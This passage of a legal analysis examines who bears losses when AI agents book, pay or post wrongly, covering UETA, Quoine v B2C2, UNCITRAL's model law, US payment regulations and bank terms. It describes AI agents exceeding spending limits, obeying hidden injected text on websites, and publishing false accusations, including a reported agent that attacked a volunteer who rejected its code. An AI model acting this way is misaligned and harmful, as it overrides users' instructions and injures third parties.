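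A user who types $4,000 instead of $400 has made a human error, but in dealing with their own AI agent. The user could argue that the agent belongs to "another person", the provider, and this might work where the provider is also the seller. Otherwise, the rest of the rule would make little sense, because the user would have to notify the provider and return to it a room that it never supplied.

Section 10(2) may be used against people with AI agents more often than by them. For example, the owner of a small guesthouse might answer an AI agent's inquiry by hand and type $19 instead of $190. The owner is then an individual who has made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If the agent accepts at once and offers no chance to correct the price, the owner can cancel.

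Section 10(1) does cover machine errors, but only where the parties have agreed on a procedure to detect them. A company might arrange with a hotel chain that any booking above $400 needs a confirmation code. If the company follows the procedure but the chain skips it, the company can cancel a booking if the code would have revealed the error. Consumers rarely have such agreements. Most errors by AI agents therefore fall under section 10(3), which leaves them to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

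### One side's mistake

American courts are cautious about releasing a person from a contract when only that person was mistaken. To be released under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which summarizes the case law, the user must have been wrong about a basic assumption of the deal, and the mistake must have seriously affected the bargain. The user must not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, or the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

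Selling a $1,900 suite for $1,900 is not unconscionable, so the user needs evidence about what the hotel knew. A court may also decide that the user bore the risk, since the user chose the software, gave it a card and perhaps could have set a hard spending cap. The law of mistake concerns false beliefs about facts, but a user who trusted the software to stay under $400 may only have made a bad prediction.

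The hotel would be in a weaker position if the AI agent had reserved twenty rooms in one guest's name, because the hotel's own records would show that it had reason to know of an error.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that needed almost no human attention. On April 19, 2017, B2C2's program sold Ether, a cryptocurrency, in 13 trades at about 10 Bitcoin per Ether, when the market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

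Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to make matching changes to the program that placed most of the standing orders on its exchange. The program could no longer get prices from elsewhere and stopped placing new orders, and the old ones gradually ran out. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ether on their behalf at the best price on offer.

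B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. That night the fallback price became the best one available. B2C2 sold two customers about 309 Ether, worth some 12 Bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,092 Bitcoin. One of the customers had only about 13.5 Bitcoin in its account.

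Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that described completed orders as irreversible, and Quoine argued that the customers' mistake had made the contracts invalid. Singapore law had two versions of this defense. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

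Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They readily found that the programs had made contracts, although neither side knew in advance that the trades would happen or at what price. They then held that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contracts, because both programs had worked as designed and produced the price. The customers had instead wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down.

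The majority compared this to a buyer who accepts a seller's offer because a third person lied to the buyer. If the seller didn't know about the lie, the sale stands. The same reasoning would protect an innocent hotel if a stranger's hidden text had misled the user's AI agent.

B2C2 also lacked the necessary knowledge. Nobody there was aware of the trades as they happened, so the majority examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he was not trying to exploit one. Boonen had twice lowered the fallback price, wanted mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 from unusual conditions, and thought that trades at that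 price were unlikely. The next morning, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought that someone who had planned to profit from a breakdown would hardly have reacted this way.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, asked what a person would have thought of the trades. In his view, anyone who saw prices 250 times the normal level would have realized that something had gone badly wrong. He also thought a court could intervene in equity when a party discovers a mistake and then insists on keeping the benefit.

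The majority had rejected a similar argument from Quoine, which wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. It did so because the traders had chosen to let programs contract for them and had not bargained for a final chance to review the terms. That reasoning is strong for professional traders who want trades within milliseconds, but less convincing for a vacationer who told an AI agent to spend no more than $400 and assumed that it would obey.

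The user with the suite has one advantage over Quoine's customers, because an AI agent that spends $1,900 against an express limit has not worked as it should, and the price of a room is plainly a term of the contract. But the user still has to show that the hotel, or whoever programmed its booking system, knew or should have known of the mistake, and a booking at the suite's usual price would not have alerted them to it.

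### When nobody wrote the rule

The Singapore Court of Appeal stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A judge could trace the strange price back to the instruction that produced it and ask Boonen why he wrote that instruction. An AI agent's actions can't be traced this way, because it can act differently on the same instruction and its choices come from billions of numerical settings that nobody selected by hand.

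It is not even clear who counts as the programmer, since several companies may have shaped the AI agent and the user wrote the final instruction. Probably none of them thought about the price of this suite. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose state of mind matters under Singapore law when such a system makes a contract without human involvement.

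The problem could work in a user's favor. Suppose the hotel accidentally lists the suite for $19, and the AI agent writes "this price is probably an error" in its log just before booking. A human guest who had written that could not hold the hotel to the price, because the guest knew of the mistake. But if the court looks only at what humans knew, a user who hadn't read the log might keep the $19 price, and would then be better off than one who had checked.

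A court could avoid this result by treating the log as the user's own knowledge, just as it treats the booking as the user's own act. But a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acted. A simpler test would be whether the price would have looked like an error to a reasonable person in the user's position. This is close to Mance's approach and to the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose. Traders would lose some certainty, since a judge could reopen a deal that their programs had closed.

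The part of the majority's test that covers what the person running a program finds out before the contract is made still applies to systems that learn. A hotel chain that notices its pricing software profiting from customers' obvious errors, and leaves it running for that reason, could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had programmed the software to do so.

### A model law for unexpected actions

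In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which expressly includes systems that are not deterministic. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators.

Article 7 of the Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. According to the guide, the factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A user who sends an AI agent to book a room would normally be that person, even though the provider runs the software. The Model Law does not cover claims against the provider, which fall under other law.

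This is much like UETA, but article 8 adds a defense. The hotel cannot rely on the booking if the user could not reasonably have expected it, and the hotel knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The guide applies this to systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result, as well as to programming errors and interference by outsiders. The user therefore does not have to show whether the AI agent malfunctioned, misread the instruction or followed a hidden line of text, and a court does not have to examine any programmer's state of mind. UNCITRAL considered adding a general rule on how to determine state of mind from a system's design and use, but left this to judges.

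The defense in Article 8 has weaknesses. As people learn that AI agents sometimes break spending limits, users will find it harder to argue that they could not have expected this. A provider's warning that its software makes mistakes could have the same effect, although the guide notes that users may not understand such information. The defense also applies only "unless otherwise agreed", so a hotel's standard terms might exclude it, subject to consumer law.

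The Model Law has legal force only where a country enacts it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that countries give it favorable consideration. Over 90 countries had by then enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, so the new one may well spread, but that could take years. Article 8 is optional even for countries that adopt the rest, because some drafters feared that it would interfere with national rules on mistake.

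Businesses can write their own rules into their contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), at the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms. The institute has not yet approved them, but in 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts.

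### Fourteen days to change one's mind

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys from a business online can usually cancel the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start at delivery. If an AI agent buys a $1,900 television instead of a $400 one, its user can send it back without proving an error or showing what the shop knew, though they may have to pay for the return. American law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so an American user depends on the shop's return policy.

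The right does not cover the hotel suite, because the directive excludes non-residential accommodation, car rental and catering when the contract sets a specific date or period. In these cases the business has set aside capacity that it may be unable to resell. The exception makes sense for hotels, but it leaves many travel bookings without this protection. A user who wants to be able to change their mind has to tell the AI agent to book a refundable rate, and the agent may miss that instruction too.

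### If the hotel had a sign of the $400 limit

Suppose now that the AI agent enters "maximum $400" in the hotel's booking form and then books the suite for $1,900 anyway. A receptionist might read this before confirming the booking, or the hotel's software might store it where nobody looks. The likely results are as follows:

| Rule | No sign of the limit | Receptionist read it first | Nobody read it |
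|---|---|---|---|
| UETA section 10(2), narrower reading | No help | No help | No help |
| American law of mistake | User pays | User can probably cancel | Depends on whether the hotel had reason to know |
| *Quoine*, majority | User pays | Contract probably void | User probably pays |
| *Quoine*, Mance's dissent | User pays | Contract probably void | User has a fair chance of cancelling |
| Model Law, article 8 | User pays | Hotel cannot rely on the booking | Depends on what the hotel should have known |
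| EU right of withdrawal | No help | No help | No help |

The last column will probably matter most, because hotels take so many bookings without human review. The *Quoine* majority looked for a person who knew, and here nobody did. Under American law, the user can instead show that the hotel had reason to know, which is easier. Section 15 of UETA also helps the user, because it treats an electronic message as received even if no individual is aware of it. But the message must reach a system that the hotel uses for messages of that type, and a box for requests about pillows and late arrivals may not qualify for notice of a spending limit.

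The messages about limits that Riedl and Desai have in mind could remove this doubt, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that can carry them. A hotel that accepted such messages would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know of the $400 limit. If a hotel instead programmed its system to discard them so that it could keep bookings it would otherwise have to refuse, it would come close to setting out to profit from other people's mistakes, which the *Quoine* majority looked for in Boonen's programming and did not find.

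## Who bears the loss when an AI agent spends or moves money wrongly?

A hotel that takes cards usually has its money long before anyone argues about the contract. Whether the user can get the $1,900 back from the bank is therefore a separate question from whether the booking is binding, and depends on how the AI agent paid. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what customers can lose to a thief, often to $50, but they protect customers much less when their own software overspends.

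### Paying from a bank account

Regulation E limits a consumer's liability only for unauthorized transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define these as transfers that a person other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit.

If the AI agent pays for the suite with the user's debit card, the $400 limit is good evidence that it had no actual authority to spend $1,900, and a user who refuses the suite gets no benefit from it. But the regulation makes an exception for any person the consumer gave an "access device", which is a card, code or other way to get into the account. Transfers by that person count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are.

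The exception applies even if the person does more than the consumer allowed. If a man lends his sister his debit card to buy $400 of groceries and she spends $1,900, he bears the whole amount. The bank has no way of knowing what he told her. Comment 2(m)-2 in the regulation's official commentary makes consumers fully liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

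Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's analysis, applies the same rule to AI agents. A consumer who gives an AI agent payment credentials is presumed to have authorized the payments it makes, even ones the consumer didn't intend. This is harsher than agency law's test of apparent authority, because handing over the credentials is enough.

The user could also argue that a transfer of $1,900 instead of $400 was "incorrect", which Regulation E lists as a separate kind of error. This will probably fail, because the bank moved the sum it was asked to. Complaining still has some value, because the bank must investigate promptly and cannot insist that the customer contact the hotel first. If the dispute reaches a court, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer.

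### Is an AI agent a "person"?

The exception covers a "person" who received the access device, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, so a user might argue that the exception doesn't apply and the bank must refund the money.

But the definition of an unauthorized transfer also uses the word "person", requiring that a person other than the consumer initiated the transfer. If the AI agent is not a person, the only person left is the user, so the payment is the user's own. The same is true of the booking if the law treats the software as a tool.

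The user could instead argue that the provider made the transfer. Meta, for example, is legally a person and runs Muse on its own computers. But a user who saved a card with the provider has furnished it with an access device, so the exception applies.

The user's case is probably strongest when the provider never received any credentials. For example, an AI agent might work in a browser on the user's laptop, where the user has already logged in to the bank. The user could then argue that the provider initiated the transfer but nobody furnished it with an access device. The bank would reply that an open session is itself a means of access. The bank's reading seems better, because the exception exists to hold customers responsible for access they chose to give.

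Goodwin considers it largely settled how losses are divided between users and banks. Financial services attorneys interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* are less sure, and expect AI agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. Goodwin is probably right about ordinary overspending, since every reading of "person" leads to much the same result. The attorneys' doubts are more justified when an outsider has interfered.

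### If a thief books the suite

Suppose instead that a thief steals the user's debit card details and books the suite. eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text of the rule, contains three levels of liability:

| When the user tells the bank | The most the user can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the transfer | $500 |
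| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier transfers, plus the full amount of later ones that a report would have prevented |

A user who reports a theft late can owe $500 only if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the later transfers (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). Suppose the user learns of the theft on Monday and reports it on Friday. If the thief booked the suite on Tuesday, the user owes only $50, because even a report at the end of Wednesday would have come too late. If the thief booked it on Thursday, the user could owe $500.

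A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Someone who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection, and so should someone who gives an AI agent a password that a thief then steals. Card networks typically go further and promise, with some exceptions, that customers will owe nothing for unauthorized debit card payments.

None of this helps a user whose AI agent made the booking without a thief's involvement. Reporting the $1,900 payment within an hour does not make it unauthorized. Telling the bank at once that the agent may no longer make payments still protects the user against the next one.

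### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, no matter how late the cardholder reports it. If a thief orders online with just the card number and other details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing. But a payment is unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks a payment arguably counts as authorized under this test even when an AI agent exceeded its actual authority.

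Courts have decided similar cases involving people. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized charges did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card.

Telling the card issuer may not end the cardholder's liability either. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a pilot used a company's card to buy fuel for flights the company had not approved. A federal appeals court rejected the argument that notifying the issuer was enough to end his apparent authority, which depended on what the fuel sellers could reasonably believe. A user who wants to stop an AI agent from spending is therefore safer removing the card from its settings or having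 the issuer cancel the number.

Credit cardholders can also dispute a charge as a billing error if they did not accept the goods or services, or if the seller did not deliver them as agreed. They must write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Goodwin believes this gives consumers more room to back out of purchases made by AI agents, and that the merchant usually bears the loss.

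A user who refuses the suite immediately can at least argue that they never accepted it. The hotel will answer that it held the room the user's software booked, and that the user's complaint is with the software. The hotel seems to have the better argument, especially if its website clearly said the room was non-refundable. A user who has already slept in the suite has almost no argument.

The hotel may still give in, because merchants with too many reversed payments (chargebacks) risk penalties from the companies that process their card payments, or losing those companies' services. Goodwin warns that some customers who merely dislike what an AI agent chose will describe it as a failure of delivery. Hotels could respond by offering partial refunds or refusing bookings they recognize as coming from AI agents.

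Credit card users are also better off during a dispute, because they can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which may take up to 90 days. A debit card user's money has already left the account, but the bank generally has to restore it provisionally if it needs more than ten business days to investigate.

### If an outsider's text steers the AI agent

The hardest case is when a hidden line of text on a travel site causes the AI agent to book the suite. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats a payment as unauthorized when a criminal hacks into a customer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. If the criminal instead persuades the customer to send the money, the payment falls outside the definition of an unauthorized transfer because the customer initiated it.

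An AI agent that follows a hidden instruction resembles the hacked phone because an outsider has taken control of the user's software. It also resembles the deceived customer, because nobody broke into anything and the agent itself made the payment with a card the user had given it. A court would limit the user's loss if it compared the agent to the phone, but would probably leave the user with the whole $1,900 if it saw the agent as acting in the user's place.

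The comparison with the phone seems somewhat stronger. If the AI agent counts as the user's tool when the hotel wants its money, it should also count as a tool when an outsider misuses it. A bank could reply that the outsider never had the card and that the user gave the card to the software's provider. It could also say that the user received a real hotel room, which may count as a benefit.

The user's case is much clearer if the hidden text makes the AI agent reveal a bank password and a thief then uses it. The Bureau treats a transfer as unauthorized if a criminal made it with account details obtained by hacking a company the customer had given them to, or by tricking the customer into revealing them. The same reasoning should cover passwords stolen from a provider or from its AI agent.

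The $1,900 payment could therefore end in four different ways:

| What happened | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent broke the $400 limit | User probably bears $1,900 | User probably bears $1,900, but can dispute having accepted the suite |
| A thief used stolen details, and the user reported it within two business days | User bears $50 at most | User bears $50 at most, and often nothing |
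| Hidden text made the AI agent book the suite | Unsettled, with a fair argument for the $50 limit | Unsettled, with the same argument |
| Hidden text made the AI agent reveal the details, a thief used them, and the user reported it within two business days | User bears $50 at most | User bears $50 at most, and often nothing |

If the hotel itself wrote the hidden text, a user who paid by credit card has another remedy. Regulation Z often lets a cardholder with a contract claim or defense against a seller use it against the card issuer too, but it excludes tort claims. The user could therefore refuse to pay the issuer because the hotel's deception allows them to cancel the contract, but could not claim damages for fraud from the issuer. This right is also limited by the price, the distance between the seller and the cardholder's home, and how much of the charge remains unpaid.

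### Businesses and wire transfers

Regulation E protects only consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. According to Goodwin, it lets a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

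Banks' contracts can leave the customer with the loss. For wire transfers, Citibank considers any request made with the right credentials to be authorized, "regardless of the identity of the individual who is actually accessing the website". A small business whose AI agent wires $19,000 to the wrong supplier will therefore have little hope of a refund from the bank. It can ask the supplier to return the money, but the supplier may have spent it.

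### New restrictions in the fall of 2026

After Meta launched Muse in September 2026, several large American banks restricted outside AI agents or made customers responsible for them. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes the October announcements, and The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) covers most of the later changes:

- **Mid-October:** JPMorgan Chase said on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts. On October 14, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting their access to consumer deposits.
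- **By October 19:** Citi said that outside AI agents could not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its banking platforms. Customers could still give certain services read-only access.
- **Late October:** JPMorgan blocked outside AI agents that used customers' login credentials.
- **By November 21:** Citi had changed its terms to treat an AI agent's transactions as approved by the customer. PNC had restricted transfers and payments by AI agents it had not approved, and Citizens had joined the other banks.
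- **November 24:** Wells Fargo's new terms took effect.

Citi's terms go furthest in one respect, because they make the customer responsible even if someone hacks the AI agent (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement's new Section 15, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, goes further and treats an AI agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The Korea Daily adds that the customer is liable even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise. The bank also accepts no duty to check what the customer allowed.

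The change closes a gap in the bank's earlier terms by covering the software directly in Section 15. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by their representatives, "including those you did not want or intend", but it defined a representative as a person, a word that also causes difficulty in Regulation E.

These changes may have little effect on the hotel booking. An AI agent that pays with a saved Wells Fargo card on the hotel's website never logs in to the bank, and Section 15 is part of an agreement about online and mobile banking. The May version left separate credit card agreements in force and generally gave them priority. A ban on logging in also doesn't stop an AI agent from paying a merchant by card. The new terms and restrictions matter more when an AI agent logs in to the user's bank account and sends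 money.

### Why the banks acted

The banks cited safety and liability as their reasons. Citi said its policy protects customers' accounts and information. JPMorgan cited the risk of thousands of "rogue agents" and said it was building its own protective tools. Bank of America wanted to work out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI agents authorize, and thought a person should approve money leaving an account. It also worried that customers might be unable to trace money an AI agent had moved.

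The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, published a paper on payments by AI agents in January 2026, months before Meta launched Muse.

Banks also have a strong commercial reason to keep AI agents out. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an AI agent could automatically move spare cash to an account paying 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. US banks have told regulators that AI agents could move idle deposits.

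That motive explains the bans better than it explains the liability terms. A bank that allows an AI agent to use an account but makes the customer responsible for its mistakes does little to stop the customer from moving savings elsewhere. Fear of having to pay refunds explains those terms well enough. Either motive could lead a bank to ban agents, or to adopt Citi's policy of allowing AI tools to read account data but not to move money.

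Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several of the banks are building their own AI assistants while tightening the terms for outside ones. If a bank's own assistant sends $1,900 when the customer asked it to send $400, the customer has a much better argument that the bank made an incorrect transfer, which Regulation E requires it to correct. Customers might reasonably prefer the bank's assistant for that reason, even if an outside one is more capable.

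### Can a bank's terms remove legal rights?

A bank's contract cannot take away consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, because the act forbids any agreement that waives them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that even trying to restrict these rights in an agreement violates the act. The Truth in Lending Act similarly limits how much card issuers can charge customers for unauthorized use.

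This rule helps only customers who already had a right that the terms could take away. When an AI agent simply exceeds its $400 limit, Regulation E probably leaves the loss with the user anyway, so Wells Fargo's terms change little. They mostly state explicitly what banks already believed.

Citi's reported term on hacking is much more doubtful. If a criminal steals a consumer's bank login from an AI agent and empties the account, the limits of $50 and $500 should apply regardless of the contract. Citi could argue that the customer gave the agent actual authority, and the Bureau accepts that customers sometimes give others such authority, but that authority would not extend to someone who hacks the agent.

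The waiver rule might also decide the hidden-text case. A bank would like to rely on its contract to establish that the customer initiated every payment the AI agent made. But if Regulation E would otherwise treat the outsider as the initiator, a contract term that says the customer did is an attempt to restrict the customer's rights. A court would have to interpret Regulation E before it could consider the bank's terms.

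Wells Fargo's terms are easier to defend because they make an exception for consumer protection law. But few customers know what that law provides, and someone who reads that they use AI agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never ask for a refund they could have had, which would save the bank money even if the term is unenforceable.

Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions on access in October, according to Albu, though officials thought the law on authorization and liability might need clarifying. They have been warier of the terms that followed. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was one of those regulators.

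A regulator can, without contradiction, approve of a bank that keeps unreliable software away from people's savings and object to one that lets the software in and leaves customers with every loss. An investigation into unfairness could also cover terms that waive no right under the federal statutes, such as terms on ordinary overspending. That case would be harder to win, because the bank could say that it only repeated the existing rule.

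### A signed record of what the user approved

Many disputes would be easier to settle if everyone could see what the user had agreed to. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to help fill this gap. The protocol uses mandates, which are digital documents that the user signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone who receives a mandate can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text.

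In the protocol's original design, the kind of mandate depends on whether the user is present for the purchase:

1. If the user is present, the AI agent finds a room and the hotel confirms the details and price. The user then signs a cart mandate for exactly that room at exactly that price.
2. If the user is away, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It might allow the AI agent to book one hotel room in Chicago next Friday for at most $400. The AI agent can then buy without asking again, as long as the purchase fits.
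3. In both cases, a payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

The greatest benefit of a mandate is that computers can check it before any money moves. If the hotel's system rejects the $1,900 booking because it exceeds the $400 limit, no loss occurs. If the hotel receives the mandate and accepts the booking anyway, the user has strong evidence for a defense of mistake.

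Card networks are moving in the same direction. Visa requires companies that offer payments by AI agents to register with it, verify the user's instructions, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Complying will probably protect these companies from network fines, according to Goodwin, but customers can still sue them for exceeding the authority they were given.

A user can bear the loss even with a perfect record of what they authorized. Suppose a signed mandate proves that the user allowed an AI agent to spend only $400, and the agent spends more. Under the official comment to Regulation E, a person who hands over a debit card is liable even when the delegate exceeds the limit, so proving that the agent overspent does not get the user a refund. The mandate shows that someone made a mistake, but another rule has to determine who pays for it.

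A mandate can also count against the user. Someone who signs a cart mandate for $1,900 without reading the price gives the hotel strong evidence against them. The signature does not show whether the AI agent described the room honestly, or whether a hidden line of text had led the agent to that room before the user signed. A thief who gets hold of the user's key can also produce a signature that looks genuine.

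A mandate also can't cover everything. Goodwin imagines an AI agent booking a connecting flight that matches all the user's instructions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never mentioned connection times, because any sensible traveler would know an hour was too short. More detailed forms would catch some of these problems, but asking the user to approve unusual prices and non-refundable bookings seems a better compromise.

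### Should the provider pay instead?

A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported on November 19. The attorney was speaking at a conference held by The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, takes a similar view and compares technology companies' handling of people's money to children playing with a new toy, according to The Korea Daily. Demchak has an obvious interest in this answer, since PNC would otherwise be a likely target for complaints, but the attorney's support makes it harder to dismiss as self-serving.

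There is a good case for making the provider pay when the user gave a clear limit. The provider can see the instruction and the purchase, and can test the software, add a confirmation step or enforce a hard spending cap. The bank can do little except block the AI agent altogether. A provider with millions of users can also spread the cost of occasional mistakes across all of them, instead of leaving one user to pay the whole $1,500.

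The case for making providers refund users is weaker when the instructions were vague. If providers had to refund every purchase a user regretted, some users would ask an agent to book "somewhere nice", stay in the hotel suite it chose, and then complain about the price. Providers would probably respond by asking users to approve almost every purchase. Requiring refunds only when an agent exceeds a recorded limit would avoid most of these problems, and signed mandates would make such breaches easy to prove.

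Payment law could implement such a rule by requiring the bank to refund the user quickly and letting the bank recover the money from the provider. Users would not have to sue a technology company over $1,500, and banks have the lawyers and bargaining power to pursue one. Neither Regulation E nor Regulation Z contains such a rule for AI agents, so a user whose bank refuses a refund has to claim against the provider directly, and the provider's terms of service may limit that claim.

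## Who answers when an AI agent harms someone who never dealt with it?

Suppose the AI agent tries to get a discount on the suite by posting a review from the user's account that falsely accuses a named clerk of stealing cash from a guest's room. The hotel suspends the clerk for two months while it investigates, and the clerk loses $6,000 in wages. The user never asked for a complaint and first learns of the review from the clerk's lawyer.

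The clerk can't rely on the rules for bookings and card payments and must show that somebody committed a tort. In the United States the review site is rarely worth suing, because a federal statute, Section 230, protects websites from most claims over what their users post. That leaves the user and the provider. The clerk is in a weaker position than the hotel because most torts require proof of fault, while the hotel can collect its $1,900 under its contract even from a user who took every possible care.

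### Was the user careless?

To win a negligence claim, the clerk must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

Establishing a duty of care is already difficult. California broadly holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). American courts apply rules like this much more readily to physical injuries than to lost wages or reputation. Many also reject negligence claims that are really about a defamatory statement. The clerk's lawyer would therefore probably plead defamation as well, but that claim also depends on whether the user was careless.

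Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 formula for breach, a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that checking each public post costs the user a dollar's worth of time, and that a false accusation does $50,000 of damage on average. If one post in 10,000 contains such an accusation, the expected loss is $5 a post, and the user is careless not to check. At one in 100,000, the expected loss is 50 cents, and the user can reasonably skip the check. The user probably doesn't know which figure is right, though the provider might.

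A court would judge the user by what a reasonable person in the same position would have known and done. Someone who asked a popular AI agent to book a room, left the default settings alone and had no reason to think it would post reviews has probably taken enough care. The following would make the delegation look careless:

- giving the AI agent the login to a review or social media account when the task needed only a card
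- telling it to get a discount "whatever it takes"
- switching off an approval step that the provider recommends for public posts
- continuing to use it unsupervised after it had made false statements about someone else

A real incident in February 2026 had several of these features. A volunteer who maintains a piece of software rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, which then wrote and published an attack on the volunteer. Yao (2026) recounts in *Acting with AI* that the person running the agent had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog with minimal instructions, and had not read the post before it appeared. Unlike the hotel guest, who only wanted a room, that person had chosen to let software publish unreviewed text.

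Courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the clerk's claim need not fail because nobody could have predicted this particular accusation. Lior, whom Yao cites, argues that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't determine how to divide the blame between the user and the developer. Lior's argument also gets stronger with each published incident. A user who has read about the software maintainer can no longer be sincerely surprised that software would accuse a stranger of theft, as a user in 2023 could have been.

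The clerk must also prove that more care would have prevented the harm. If the user's mistake was to switch off an approval step, the user can reply, sometimes truthfully, that they would have clicked "approve" without reading. If a rival of the clerk had planted a hidden instruction on a web page, the user would blame the rival and have a good chance of escaping liability, unless the precautions the user neglected were meant to stop such attacks. If the user and the provider were both careless, a court can hold both liable and divide the damages between them. Some states let the clerk collect the whole sum from either.

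### The accusation as defamation

Defamation fits the clerk's injury better. The accusation is plainly false and damaging, but the clerk must also show that the defendant published it with the required degree of fault. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court barred states from holding publishers liable without fault for defaming private individuals, at least on matters of public concern. Most states require proof of negligence. If the agent had accused a senator, the senator would have to prove that the user knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, which is impossible if the user never saw it.

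The clerk might try the argument that helped the hotel. If the AI agent is only the user's tool, then the review is the user's own statement, just as the booking was the user's own act. But even if a court agrees, the clerk has proved only that the user published the review, not that the user was at fault. Inventing a theft is very careless, and a human who did it would lose in court. Here, though, the software invented the theft, and the user, the only possible defendant besides the provider, may have behaved sensibly.

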